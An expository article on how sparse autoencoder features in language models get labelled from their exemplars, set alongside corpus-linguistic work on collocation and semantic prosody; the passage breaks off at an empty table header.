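# When a feature's apparent meaning comes from its usual company rather than its content

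## Features, labels, and the difference between content and usual company

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of its work on language models involves features and labels. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that researchers treat as standing for one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. A label, also called an explanation, is a short description of a feature written by a person or a program. Most labels are inferred from examples. The labeller reads passages that activate the feature and writes down what they seem to have in common. But passages can have more than one thing in common. If they all contain the same stock phrase, they probably also come from the same sort of occasion, because people keep most stock phrases for particular occasions. The labeller can't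 tell from the passages alone whether the feature tracks the phrase or the occasion.

### From text to features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small model in which a single Arabic letter often became two tokens. One feature was typically active only on the last token of a letter, and another was active on the first.

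The model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often thousands long, and these lists are the model's internal activity. In a model that generates text from left to right, the list for a given token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's list for the latest token.

In some layers, each number in such a list is the output of a single unit, or neuron. A few neurons have a clear subject, but most do not, which makes the list hard to interpret one number at a time. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web browsers' requests to servers, and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. This works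 if few of those things come up at once. On this view, the natural unit is a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions across the whole list. A feature's activation measures how strongly its direction is present at a given token.

Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features out of many. It has two parts. The encoder turns the list of numbers at one token into a much longer list, with one activation for each feature and zeros nearly everywhere. This longer list is the sparse code. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results, which should come close to the original activity:

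$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the model's activity at one token, **b** is a constant offset, **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is that feature's activation. The number of features, *m*, is usually much larger than the number of entries in **x**. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary.

Training reduces both the gap between the original activity and its reconstruction and, in the common design, a penalty that grows with the size of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Neither term measures meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that rewarding accurate reconstruction and sparsity is separate from recovering any particular concept. Bricken and colleagues raised a related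 risk. Because the autoencoder learns only from the model's activity, a feature could in theory reflect a regularity in the training text without affecting what the model does next. To check their Arabic feature for this, they set its activation to zero, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

Dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues started from a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. Eight months later Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any one token. The activity rebuilt from these features accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the original, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. In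 the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

### How a feature gets its name

This process produces a numbered list of features. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is number 31164353 in the largest of the three Claude dictionaries. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the feature's activation at every token, and pull out passages where it was high. These passages, called exemplars, are usually among those that activate the feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues drew theirs from the top 20 texts for each feature and coloured each token by how strongly it activated the feature. A labeller reads the exemplars and writes a label. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a series of informal research notes, still describes this as the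 standard way to characterise a feature.

People now read few of the exemplars themselves, because a dictionary usually has 100,000 to 10 million features (McCann, 2026, *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*), far too many for anyone to inspect. Instead, they usually give a feature's exemplars to an ordinary language model and ask it for a common label, as *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains for general readers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its own labelling pipeline costs only $200 per million features.

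Labels are also very short, even when experts write them. McCann examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand and found that the labels averaged about three words. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features across two models and 18 layers. Some of the labellers' notes on these features were more specific, with remarks such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages", but a reader who sees only the label misses this detail.

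A careful labeller also tests a feature on inputs beyond its exemplars. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a few lines of Python. The feature could have represented Python, spelling mistakes, or bugs, so they tried other inputs. It was also active on the same bug in C and Scheme, which ruled out a feature for Python only. It was not active on the same misspelling in an English sentence, which ruled out a general detector of typing errors. It was active on division by zero, which involves no misspelling. They settled on errors in code as the label, and added that many other features probably represent particular kinds of errors.

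They then steered the model, adding or subtracting a feature's direction while it ran to see how its output changed. When they set the code-error feature to a high value on a program without a bug, Claude produced an error message anyway. When they set it far below zero on a program with a bug, Claude gave the output that the correct program would have produced. Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when they set the feature for the bridge to ten times its highest natural activation.

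Steering matters for labels because a feature's effect on the model's output can suggest a different meaning from the text that activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature whose exemplars are mostly sentences about competition in business and finance. A labeller who saw only those exemplars would write something about commercial rivalry, but the feature raises the probability of words related to war. Together, the exemplars and the effect on output suggest a feature for war as a figure of speech, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

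### Once upon a time

Taken literally, "once upon a time" places an event at some unstated point in the past. English storytellers have used some form of it since at least the fourteenth century, and most people now meet it at the start of a children's story. Translators used it for the Brothers Grimm's German opening, which literally means "it was once", and for Hans Christian Andersen's Danish one, which means "there was once". The literal meanings differ a little, but all three phrases open a story.

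The content of a word, phrase or feature is what it stands for, regardless of where it usually appears. Its usual company is the words, topics and situations that typically surround it. For "once upon a time", the content is a vague past date and the usual company is princesses, millers, bedtime and the first line of a page. The difference is even greater for idioms. The labelling instructions in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), a study of autoencoders for rare concepts, include a worked example with three exemplars, built on "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The sample label describes common idioms that convey positive sentiment and correctly omits moons and cows.

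People disagree about where content ends and usual company begins. "Once upon a time" has opened tales for six centuries and has arguably come to mean that a tale is starting. If so, some of its company has become content. Linguists have a similar dispute about semantic prosody, the good or bad tone associated with a word because of the words it usually appears with. The distinction is even less certain for features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their exact nature a hotly debated topic, and Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The distinction is still useful in practice, because treating an association as content leads to different predictions than treating it as company.

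Suppose a feature is active on "once upon a time" in twenty exemplars, all of them openings of children's stories. It could stand for the wording, for the genre (in which case it would be active throughout a fairy tale), or for the prediction that a story is about to begin, whatever words lead up to it. The table shows what each reading implies for four kinds of passage.

| Passage | Wording | Genre | Story about to begin |
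|---|---|---|---|
| The first line of a fairy tale, "Once upon a time there was a miller" | active | active | active |
| A column on banking which remarks that, once upon a time, the manager knew every customer | active | inactive | inactive |
| The middle of a fairy tale, with the wolf already in the grandmother's bed | inactive | active | inactive |
| A transcript in which a child asks for a bedtime story and a parent agrees | inactive | inactive | active |

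The three readings differ only in the last three rows, and the exemplars all belong to the first row. More exemplars of the same kind would therefore not help the labeller choose between the readings.

Actual labels for such features vary in this way. Neuronpedia, a public website that lists features with machine-written labels, has a page for a feature from an early layer of GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model. One program labelled it as phrases indicating a sequence of events starting with "Once", and another as instances of the phrase "Once upon a time". The first label fits "Once the rain stopped, we left", for example, but the second does not. The page also lists the output tokens that the feature's direction promotes most. "Upon" comes first, which suggests that the feature represents the wording, though most of the list is word fragments with no obvious connection. A feature from a late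 layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 has a Neuronpedia label about fairy tale structures or themes, which describes the genre instead. Its top tokens include "fond" and "childhood", but also word fragments with similar scores. A third feature, from Google's Gemma 2, has a Neuronpedia label that mentions no phrase, only "the beginning of a significant narrative or story element". The three features come from different models, so all the labels could be right, but a reader cannot check this from the labels alone.

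Anthropic's May 2026 notes describe two features with similar exemplars, mostly computer code that mentioned the colour green. Both were active when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red. Suppressing the other left the answer unchanged, but when the researchers asked for the hexadecimal code for green, the six-character form that web pages use for colours, the model gave the code for blue. One feature had to do with naming the colour and the other with writing it as a number, and Anthropic could not have told them apart from the exemplars.

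In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to exemplar-based labels in general, that they describe what the examples have in common, which need not be what the feature represents. They instead insert a feature's direction straight into a language model they tuned to describe such directions in words, without showing it any exemplars. But they tuned the model on labels from Neuronpedia, which came from exemplars. If the original labellers mistook a genre for a phrase, the model could have learned the same mistake.

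Adding passages like those in the second row of the table separates the readings more directly. A hard negative is a non-activating passage chosen because it closely resembles the activating ones. If the story feature stayed inactive on the banking column, that column would be a hard negative, and a label that named only the phrase would wrongly predict activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis and grade the evidence for it. Selected exemplars alone count as weak evidence, and correct predictions on unseen activating and non-activating passages count as moderate. The stronger grade requires hard negatives, counterexamples, and evidence that the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

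Testers can also keep the situation and change the words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite passages that activate a supposed reasoning feature, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and syntax. The model also writes passages that contain the suspected wording but no reasoning. For the story feature, a rewrite might begin "Long ago, in a far country, there lived a miller". If the feature did not activate on the rewrite, the wording would be the better explanation of the original activation. The label "children's stories" would then be wrong, but the feature would not be defective, since, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a feature for particular words need not stay active when those words are replaced.

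## Collocation: how linguists measure the company a word keeps

Linguists studied how much a word's surroundings reveal about it long before language models existed, and they developed ways to count those surroundings. Collocation is their term for the habitual occurrence of two words within a few words of each other. J. R. Firth, the first person to hold a chair of general linguistics in Britain, proposed the term in "Modes of Meaning" and developed it in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930–1955* (1957), which contains his most quoted sentence, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". His example was "ass", which English speakers of the time habitually used in phrases such as "you silly ass" and "don't be such an ass". Firth held that this habit was one of the word's meanings. Similarly, "cow" often occurs near "milk", while "lioness" and "tigress" do not.

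For Firth, collocation covered only the accompanying words. The speakers, their actions, the objects around them and the effect of what they said belonged to a separate level of analysis, which he called the context of situation. A labeller who can't decide whether a feature tracks the phrase "once upon a time" or the start of a story is choosing between these two levels. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, show that computer scientists usually quote Firth's sentence to support a distributional theory of meaning based only on the accompanying words.

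Firth also described collocation as "mutual expectancy", meaning that each word leads a reader to expect the other, not just that the two appear side by side. He did not say how to measure this, but Brunila and LaViolette compare it to pointwise mutual information, a statistic that linguists later adopted to measure collocation.

### Counting the neighbours

A study of collocation starts with a corpus, a body of text collected for research, and a word to study, called the node. The researcher makes a concordance, which lists every occurrence of the node, each in the middle of a line with a few words on either side. People made concordances by hand for centuries. Stubbs (2007) describes Alexander Cruden's 1737 concordance of the Bible, which gave eight or ten words of text with each node and sometimes grouped the lines in which "darkness" occurred with "light" or "day".

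The researcher then chooses a span, often four words on each side of the node, and counts the words that fall inside it. These are the node's collocates. Evert (2011), in *Statistical Association and Multiword Expressions*, demonstrates the count on a passage of 108 words from Dickens in which Mr Pickwick chases his hat. With a span that stops at the end of a sentence, the concordance for "hat" has three lines:

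| Before | Node | After |
|---|---|---|
| requisite in catching a | hat | |
| wind, and Mr. Pickwick's | hat | rolled sportively before it |
| Pickwick puffed, and the | hat | rolled over and over |

"Rolled" occurs three times in the passage. Two of these fall within the span, so the count for "hat" and "rolled" is two.

Linguists measure collocation because they distrust intuition. Stubbs points out that speakers can name a few collocates of a word but cannot estimate how frequent they are. In *Metacognition of frequency, directional association strength, and dispersion of MWEs*, Zhong, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked 94 people, about a third of them native speakers of English, to rate how often they met each of 300 pairs such as "salt and pepper", and compared the ratings with counts from a corpus of about 950 million words. The correlations were positive but below 0.5. When the researchers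 divided both the ratings and the counts into thirds, fewer than half of the pairs landed in the same third. People rated the most frequent third higher than the rest, but native speakers did not reliably rate the middle third above the lowest. Some of the mismatch may arise because the question was about each person's own experience of English, while the corpus covers many people's.

### Observed and expected counts

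Raw counts can also mislead, because two common words will often occur together by chance. The Brown corpus contains about a million words of American English, and "is to" occurs in it 260 times. Only 132 other pairs of adjacent words are as common. But "is" occurs about 10,000 times and "to" about 26,000 times. Evert calculates that shuffling all the words in the corpus would still put "is" directly before "to" about 267 times, slightly more than in the actual text.

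The expected count follows from the frequencies of the two words. Suppose a corpus has *N* words, the node *n* occurs *f*(*n*) times, and the collocate *c* occurs *f*(*c*) times. After shuffling, the chance that any given position holds *c* is *f*(*c*)/*N*. There are *f*(*n*) positions next to a node on one side, so the expected number of meetings, *E*, is *f*(*n*)*f*(*c*)/*N*. The observed number, *O*, is the actual count of the pair, *f*(*n*,*c*). Dividing one by the other gives

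$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{f(n,c)\,N}{f(n)\,f(c)}$$

Stubbs illustrates the calculation with round figures for "cause" and "trouble". In a corpus of a million words, "cause" occurs 100 times, "trouble" occurs 50 times, and they occur together 10 times. The count expected by chance is 100 × 50 / 1,000,000 = 0.005, or about one co-occurrence in every 200 random shuffles of the corpus. The words therefore occur together 10 / 0.005 = 2,000 times as often as chance predicts.

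Stubbs also gives two scores that use the same counts, the I-value and the T-value:

$$I = \log_2\frac{O}{E} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{O-E}{\sqrt{O}}$$

The I-value, which is the pointwise mutual information that Brunila and LaViolette compare to Firth's idea, is the same ratio on a logarithmic scale, so each extra point means that the ratio has doubled. For "cause" and "trouble" it is log₂ 2,000, or about 10.97. The T-value is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of the observed count, which is a rough estimate of how much that count would vary by chance. For the same pair it is 9.995 / 3.162, or about 3.16. Researchers often want a T-value above 2 before they treat a pair as more than chance, as Zhong and colleagues did when they chose their word pairs.

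The I-value is higher for words that seldom occur apart, even if they are rare, while the T-value is higher for pairs that occur many times, even if each word often occurs with other words. If the corpus were ten times as large and every count grew in proportion, the ratio would still be 2,000 and the I-value would still be 10.97, but the T-value would rise to about 10, because the evidence would be 100 co-occurrences instead of 10. If instead "cause" were ten times as common in the original corpus but occurred with "trouble" no more often, the I-value would fall to 7.64 and the T-value would hardly change. The table gives both scores for Stubbs's pair, two pairs from Evert's figures for the Brown corpus, and a pair that occurs only once.

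| Pair, in about a million words | Observed | Expected | O/E | I-value | T-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cause" and "trouble" | 10 | 0.005 | 2,000 | 10.97 | 3.16 |
| "of the" | 9,702 | 2,187 | 4.4 | 2.15 | 76.3 |
| "is to" | 260 | 267 | 0.98 | −0.04 | −0.41 |
| Two words that each occur 100 times and meet once | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 6.64 | 0.99 |

On real data the scores can produce lists with almost nothing in common. Evert ranked the collocates of "bucket" in the British National Corpus, which has about 100 million words. The I-value list starts with oddities such as "fourteen-record", "anti-sweat" and "axe-blade", several of which occur only once in the corpus. The T-value list has "water" in second place, but the rest of the top six are "a", "and", "with", "of" and "the". When Evert required words to occur with "bucket" at least five times, the I-value list improved a great deal and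 included "slop", "spade" and "mop".

### What the scores depend on

The last row of the table shows how easily a high ratio can arise. Two words that each occur 100 times in a million words and appear together once, perhaps by accident, have a ratio of 100. The T-value guards against this, since 0.99 is well short of 2, but only by requiring the words to appear together more times.

A deeper difficulty is that people don't choose words at random. Grammar alone puts "of" before "the" far more often than shuffling would, and a text about one subject repeats that subject's vocabulary. Many uninteresting pairs therefore exceed their expected count. Repetition within a few texts can also make a pair look more widespread than it is, so linguists separately measure dispersion, which is how evenly a word or phrase is spread across different texts.

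The result also depends on the researcher's choices. *50-something years of work on collocations* (2013) lists several that any definition of a collocation involves, including how many words it may contain, how often it must occur, and how far apart its words may be. The simple formula allows one position for each node, but a span of four words on each side has eight. If Stubbs's ten meetings came from such a span, the expected count would be 0.04, the ratio would be 250 and the I-value would be 7.97. This correction lowers every pair's I-value by three, so the ranking stays the same, but uncorrected scores from different spans cannot be compared. Lancaster University's *Collocation calculator instructions* cover 12 association measures, each with a second version that corrects for the size of the span.

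A wider span also yields different words. Evert used a third measure, log-likelihood, to list the nouns most strongly associated with "sell" in the British National Corpus. Within two words to the right of the verb, the top five were "share", "goods", "product", "house" and "ticket". When Evert counted nouns anywhere in the same sentence, "price", "company" and "market" moved to the top, and "buyer", "profit" and "owner" joined the list. The narrow span mostly picks out objects of the verb, while the wide one picks up traces of the commercial situation around it, part of what Firth called the context of situation.

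Bakowski (2026), in *The power of context*, studied 135 pairs of near-synonyms in Hindi, with one word in each pair from Sanskrit and the other from Persian or Arabic. Bakowski chose a window of five words on each side, reasoning that larger windows bring out broader relations. Bakowski trained a program to summarise each word's company as a list of numbers, and a classifier to predict the word's origin from that list. The classifier was right about 88 percent of the time on words left out of its training. Two words can evidently have nearly the same meaning and still keep different company, so it is risky to infer a word's content directly from its collocates.

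The choice of corpus matters just as much. Even with the five-meeting minimum, the two strongest collocates of "bucket" by I-value were "single-record" and "randomize". These come from computing, where a bucket is a unit of data storage, and a corpus without technical writing would be unlikely to contain them. Stubbs checked for this problem by comparing the collocates of "cause" in four corpora, and found that the word's company was negative in roughly 80 percent of cases. The four lists shared a core but also differed according to the topics of the texts. The core is better evidence about "cause" itself because it depends less on topic, but a researcher with only one of the corpora could not have identified it. Evert, Uhrig and colleagues (2017) compared association measures on a large scale in *E-VIEW-Alation* and found that the quality of a corpus matters more than its size.

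### A feature's exemplars as a concordance

Reading a feature's exemplars is a little like reading a concordance. The tokens that activate the feature correspond to the node, the text around them to the span, and the exemplars to a selection of concordance lines. The analogy fails at one important point, because a linguist chooses the node and knows which word it is, whereas a labeller has to work out what the activating tokens have in common.

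The selection is also biased. A linguist with too many concordance lines can take a random sample, but a labeller usually sees only the passages that activate the feature most strongly. The feature viewer in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows these by default. If a feature responds strongly to the openings of fairy tales and weakly to "once" in many other settings, the top passages will all be fairy tales. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a broader sample, with up to ten of the strongest passages and five more from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations, but half of a full set of thirty still comes from the top quarter.

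Each of those passages contains the activating token and up to 32 tokens before it. This window is much wider than a linguist's four words and closer to the whole sentences that put "price" and "market" at the top of Evert's list for "sell". A labeller who reads such passages sees much of the situation as well as the wording.

The labeller sees an observed count but not an expected one. If "miller" appears in 12 of 20 exemplars, the importance of that count depends on how common the word is in the text the exemplars came from. Twelve would be striking in a general corpus but less so in a collection of Grimm's tales. Passages that do not activate the feature would provide a comparison, but with exemplars alone, the labeller has to estimate the expected count from general knowledge.

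Even a word that passes this comparison may not be what activates the feature. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) reports an equivalent problem in image models. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active, but the model mixes information from the whole image, so those patches may only accompany the cause. One feature appeared to respond to an open mouth. Han and colleagues traced which parts of the image activated it, found that it also needed eyes and a nose, and described it as a feature for a roaring face.

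New text can expose a similar gap in language models. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests features on passages generated to activate them. Eight of the features had scored above 0.9 out of 1 on an automated test of how well a description fits, yet none of the new passages activated them. Three of these may have failed because the new passages had nothing before the text that was supposed to activate the feature. For the other five, the exemplars had suggested a pattern clear enough to describe, but passages written to follow it did not activate the feature.

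## Semantic prosody and what readers infer from it

Collocation scores show which words a node attracts, but not what those words have in common. They often share a favourable or unfavourable tone, which linguists call the node's semantic prosody. The corpus linguist John Sinclair published an early example in a 1987 study of the verb "set". He found that the subjects of "set in" mostly named unpleasant states, such as rot, decay, malaise and despair. The literal meaning, roughly "to begin and seem likely to last", would suit good things equally well, but a writer who reports that contentment has set in will probably sound ironic.

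The name "semantic prosody" came slightly later. According to *Semantic prosody for the 21st Century* (Louw and Chateau, 2010), Sinclair was using it by 1988, and Louw first put it into print in 1993. The name is an analogy with speech, where the sound of a vowel can depend on the sounds next to it.

The best-known example is the verb "cause". In a count of about 250 occurrences, Stubbs (1995) found that roughly 80 percent had negative company, 18 percent neutral and 2 percent positive. Larger collections of text show a similar pattern. The psychologists Hauser and Schwarz (2023) list the ten most frequent collocates within four words to the right of "cause" in a corpus of web pages. They include "problems", "death", "damage", "harm", "pain" and "cancer", and only "effect", "action" and arguably "serious" are neutral. Dictionaries have usually defined the verb neutrally, as making something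 happen, but the corpus-based Macmillan dictionary, which Louw and Chateau quote, adds "usually something bad".

### Tone, topic and connotation

Semantic preference is a word's tendency to occur with words from one area of meaning, such as illness. The linguist Alan Partington's example is "absolutely", which tends to go with strong or extreme words. *Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation* (Ma, Pastells and colleagues, 2025) lists "delighted" and "splendid" among them, but also "appalling" and "intolerable", so "absolutely" has a clear preference without a clear tone. Partington also thought that a preference links a word to particular other words, while a prosody can affect a longer stretch of text.

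Semantic preference and semantic prosody overlap in practice. Bednarek (2008), in *Semantic preference and semantic prosody re-examined*, treats a word's habit of occurring with bad things as a semantic preference for an unusually broad area of meaning. Bednarek quotes Stubbs's rule of thumb that one might be able to list every English word for quantities and sizes, but not every word for unpleasant things. "Cause" has both habits, since many of its collocates relate to illness and most, medical or not, refer to bad things.

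Connotation is harder to separate from prosody. A word's connotations are the ideas it brings to mind. "Urchin", for example, suggests mischief, and Louw pointed out that people also know roughly how urchins behave, where they live and how little money they have. Speakers can usually report these connotations when asked. Prosody is less accessible, and most linguists who use the term say it takes a corpus to find. Ma and colleagues note that not everyone accepts this distinction, and Stubbs seems to treat the two terms as synonyms.

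### "Lack" and other hard cases

Hauser and Schwarz say that the verb "lack" has positive semantic prosody because its typical collocates are good things, such as "skills", "power", "resources" and "knowledge". But "he lacks skill" is a criticism, so a reader who judged the sentence by the words that usually accompany "lack" would get its tone backwards.

Other verbs have the opposite combination. "Alleviate", "heal", "relieve" and "soothe" nearly always occur with words for suffering, and "tackle" with words for problems, yet none of them seems to have become unpleasant. Partington's explanation, given in a footnote, is that a word does not take on the tone of its collocates if it opposes or reduces what they name. Bednarek thinks this deserves much more prominence, and proposes separating a word's semantic preference, which depends on the words around it, from its semantic prosody, which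 is the attitude it expresses. "Ease" and "soothe" would then have a negative preference and probably a positive prosody. "Lack" would have a positive preference and a negative prosody, whereas Hauser and Schwarz call its prosody positive.

The difference is partly about terms, but it affects how one reads a set of examples. Suppose a feature's examples all contain the verb "lack". A labeller who counted the nouns might write "skills and resources", while one who read the whole sentences would write "something missing". The nouns accurately show which words appear with "lack", but the verb makes the sentences about not having skills or resources.

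### What kind of claim it is

Linguists have used "semantic prosody" in at least three ways. Some use it for an observed surplus of good or bad collocates. For Louw it was "a consistent aura of meaning with which a form is imbued by its collocates", which implies that the collocates change the word's meaning. Sinclair used it for the speaker's reason for choosing an expression. In his example, people use "budge" to express frustration when something won't move despite pressure. Counting good and bad collocates would miss most of this.

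Whitsitt (2005) criticised the concept's shifting definitions and Louw's claim that a word absorbs meaning from the words it usually appears with, giving "alleviate" as one counterexample. Morley and Partington (2009) concede that "a certain amount of confusion and debate" would be an understatement, but they defend the concept and offer "evaluative prosody" as an alternative name. A common defence is that speakers choose words together to keep a consistent attitude through a sentence. On this view, a verb's frequent use with negative words is evidence of how people build sentences, and the verb itself need not have absorbed any negative meaning.

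Bednarek raises a further difficulty for the idea that "cause" has acquired a negative connotation. Linguists who claim that it is acquiring one also say that native speakers cannot detect this by intuition, so it is unclear what would confirm the claim. More concordance lines would not, since "tackle" could occur only with problems and still sound favourable. Stubbs suggested that the change is gradual and that "cause" is close to sounding negative even out of context. Most things "caused" in print are bad, and this pattern did develop between Early Modern English and the present. But it is a pattern in text, and experiments are needed to show whether the verb makes readers expect something bad.

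### Who decides what is good or bad

Even the observation depends on someone's judgment. Dilts and Newman (2006), in *A note on quantifying "good" and "bad" prosodies*, complain that researchers sort collocates into good and bad without saying how. They accept that most of the results are reasonable, but another researcher could not repeat the procedure. Bednarek cites Stubbs, who counted "activists", "leftwing", "liberal", "students" and "young" as signs that "intellectuals" has negative connotations, because people in many circles would take these words negatively. Readers in other circles would not, so the percentage of collocates counted as negative would depend on who was counting.

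Dilts and Newman tried to take the analyst out of the process. They began with ratings that Charles Osgood and colleagues had collected in the 1950s. People had rated 20 concepts, such as snow and sin, on 76 scales with opposite adjectives at the ends, such as kind and cruel. Each pair had a correlation with the good–bad scale, from 1.0 for good and bad themselves down to 0.1 for fast and slow. Dilts and Newman then counted how often each adjective came directly before a given noun in the British National Corpus, and scored the noun as follows:

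$$\text{Prosody}(n)=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{p(a_i,n)}{p(a_i,n)+p(\bar a_i,n)} \qquad\qquad p(a,n)=\frac{F(a,n)}{F(a)}$$

*F*(*a*) is the number of times adjective *a* occurs, and *F*(*a*,*n*) is the number of times it comes before noun *n*, so *p* is the share of the adjective's occurrences that come before that noun. In each pair, *a*ᵢ is the adjective with the larger share and *ā*ᵢ is its opposite. The weight *w*ᵢ is the pair's correlation with good–bad, with a minus sign if *a*ᵢ is the bad one.

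The worked example is "analogy". "Good analogy" occurs eight times in the corpus and "bad analogy" only twice, but "good" is a much more common word, so "bad" has the larger share relative to its frequency and the pair contributes −0.57. "False analogy" occurs twice and "true analogy" once, which contributes −0.46. "Cruel analogy" occurs once and "kind analogy" never, which contributes −0.52. The total is −1.55. The single occurrence of "cruel analogy" supplies a third of the score, much as a single co-occurrence could give two rare words a high I-value.

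The nouns with the highest scores were "support", "government" and "home". "Joke" scored lowest, followed by "grin", with "laughter" and a surprising number of body parts close behind. Dilts and Newman then checked the humorous nouns against all the adjectives that occur with them. "Joke" attracted "cruel", "sick" and "macabre", and "good joke" occurred 28 times, when about 68 would be expected by chance. "Laughter" attracted "raucous" and "mocking". They took this as support for the method, but they had to judge by eye which of these adjectives were negative, the step they had set out to remove. They also acknowledge that the method works only for nouns, looks only at the word directly before them, and uses only 152 adjectives.

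A simpler answer is to have many people rate the collocates. In *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, Hauser and Schwarz (2022) took a verb's 100 most common collocates, looked up existing ratings of their pleasantness on a 9-point scale where 5 is neutral, and averaged them, giving more weight to frequent collocates. Four verbs that usually appear with unpleasant words averaged 3.90, and four that usually appear with pleasant words averaged 6.10. Anyone with the same corpus and ratings can repeat this. But the average still measures only the collocates, not the verb's own meaning, so it would class "lack" as favourable.

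### Does the tone belong to the word?

The tone also varies with the kind of text. Bednarek reports that in a large general corpus "responsibility for" is followed by bombings, murders and kidnappings, while in a corpus of business English it is followed by budgets, products and decisions. "Erupted" has a negative prosody in hard news and a positive one in sports reports, where it presumably describes the crowd.

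This argument has centred on the verb "cause". The linguist Susan Hunston proposed, from examples in *New Scientist*, that its negative prosody is limited to cases involving "human self-interest". Louw and Chateau disagreed and looked for evidence in scientific writing. In about a million words of natural science from the British National Corpus, the most frequent lexical collocate of "cause" was "damage" (23 occurrences), followed by "changes", "change", "DNA", "reduction" and "differences". In science and engineering essays by British university students, the list began with "error" and "problems" but also included "flow", "pressure", "field" and "magnetic".

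Louw and Chateau conclude that impersonal scientific contexts "smooth" the prosody and that it returns when people are involved. They found the same pattern with "give rise to". They counted six of its 30 occurrences in the student essays as clearly negative, and nearly all six involved people, as in a sentence about suffering and opposition to future projects. Their conclusion is closer to Hunston's position than they acknowledge. They also ask whether Hunston's counterexamples came from non-native writers, or from writers who had no better verb available. Unless someone checks those texts, the same reply could be used to dismiss almost any counterexample to the claim.

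Much of the variation may arise because a single word is the wrong unit of analysis. Sinclair found the negative tone in only some uses of "set in", and Louw found that the tone of "build up" depends on whether the verb has an object. Bednarek separated literal from metaphorical uses of "short-sighted" in the British National Corpus and found that the literal ones occurred with "eyes", "glasses" and "patients", and the metaphorical ones with "selfish", "narrow-minded" and "irresponsible". A count that combined the two senses would not describe either one accurately. A verb and its related noun can also differ. Newspapers use "erupt" for people and their quarrels, but "eruption" usually for volcanoes.

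Some prosodies belong to a grammatical pattern rather than to a particular content word. Chinese forms its most common passive with the marker *bei*, which has no concrete meaning. Ma and colleagues cite counts in which this passive had negative collocates in 66 percent of cases in literary texts and 51.5 percent in news. About 80 percent of English passives with "be" express neutral content. When the researchers asked Google Translate and ChatGPT to translate "I was praised by my teacher", both used *bei*, which is grammatical but suggests that the praise was a misfortune. The researchers then trained three translation models further on 900 sentence pairs, 476 in which a human translator had used *bei* for something bad and 424 in which the translator had used the active voice instead. All three models became better at choosing when to use *bei*. Since the pairs came from fiction and were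 picked to make the contrast clear, the result does not show how the models would handle ordinary text, where *bei* appears in more varied contexts.

If the tone belongs to a pattern, listing the words in a set of exemplars may not reveal it. A labeller could see a different verb in every passage and miss that the passages share a construction that people mostly use for misfortunes.

### What readers infer

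Louw was originally interested in what a reader can infer when a word appears in unusual company. He discussed a speaker who said that links with departments in Britain were "symptomatic of" the University of Zimbabwe's high reputation. "Symptomatic of" usually goes with something bad, and Louw concluded that the speaker really thought the university badly needed help. Bednarek is more cautious, because unusual company can signal irony or a hidden attitude, but it can also be a joke, a character's point of view, or nothing in particular. An online description of Walt Whitman's poems praised his style as "totally modern", although linguists had listed "totally" among words that usually go with something bad. Bednarek thinks the inference is reasonable only for words that very strongly tend to appear in certain company, and not always then.

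Hauser and Schwarz ran a series of experiments to test whether ordinary readers respond to prosody. In each experiment, people read the same text with one of two near-synonyms, only one of which had a marked prosody. The clearest test used an invented medical outcome so that nobody would already have an opinion about it. They told 405 people that swallowing a substance either "causes" or "produces" endocrination of abdominal lipid tissue, and asked whether endocrination was good or bad. Of those who read "causes", 72.9 percent said it was bad, compared with 48.5 percent of those who read "produces", which is about what guessing would give. If the two groups were about the same size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap even half as large.

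| Wording | People | What they judged | Word with a marked prosody | Near-synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
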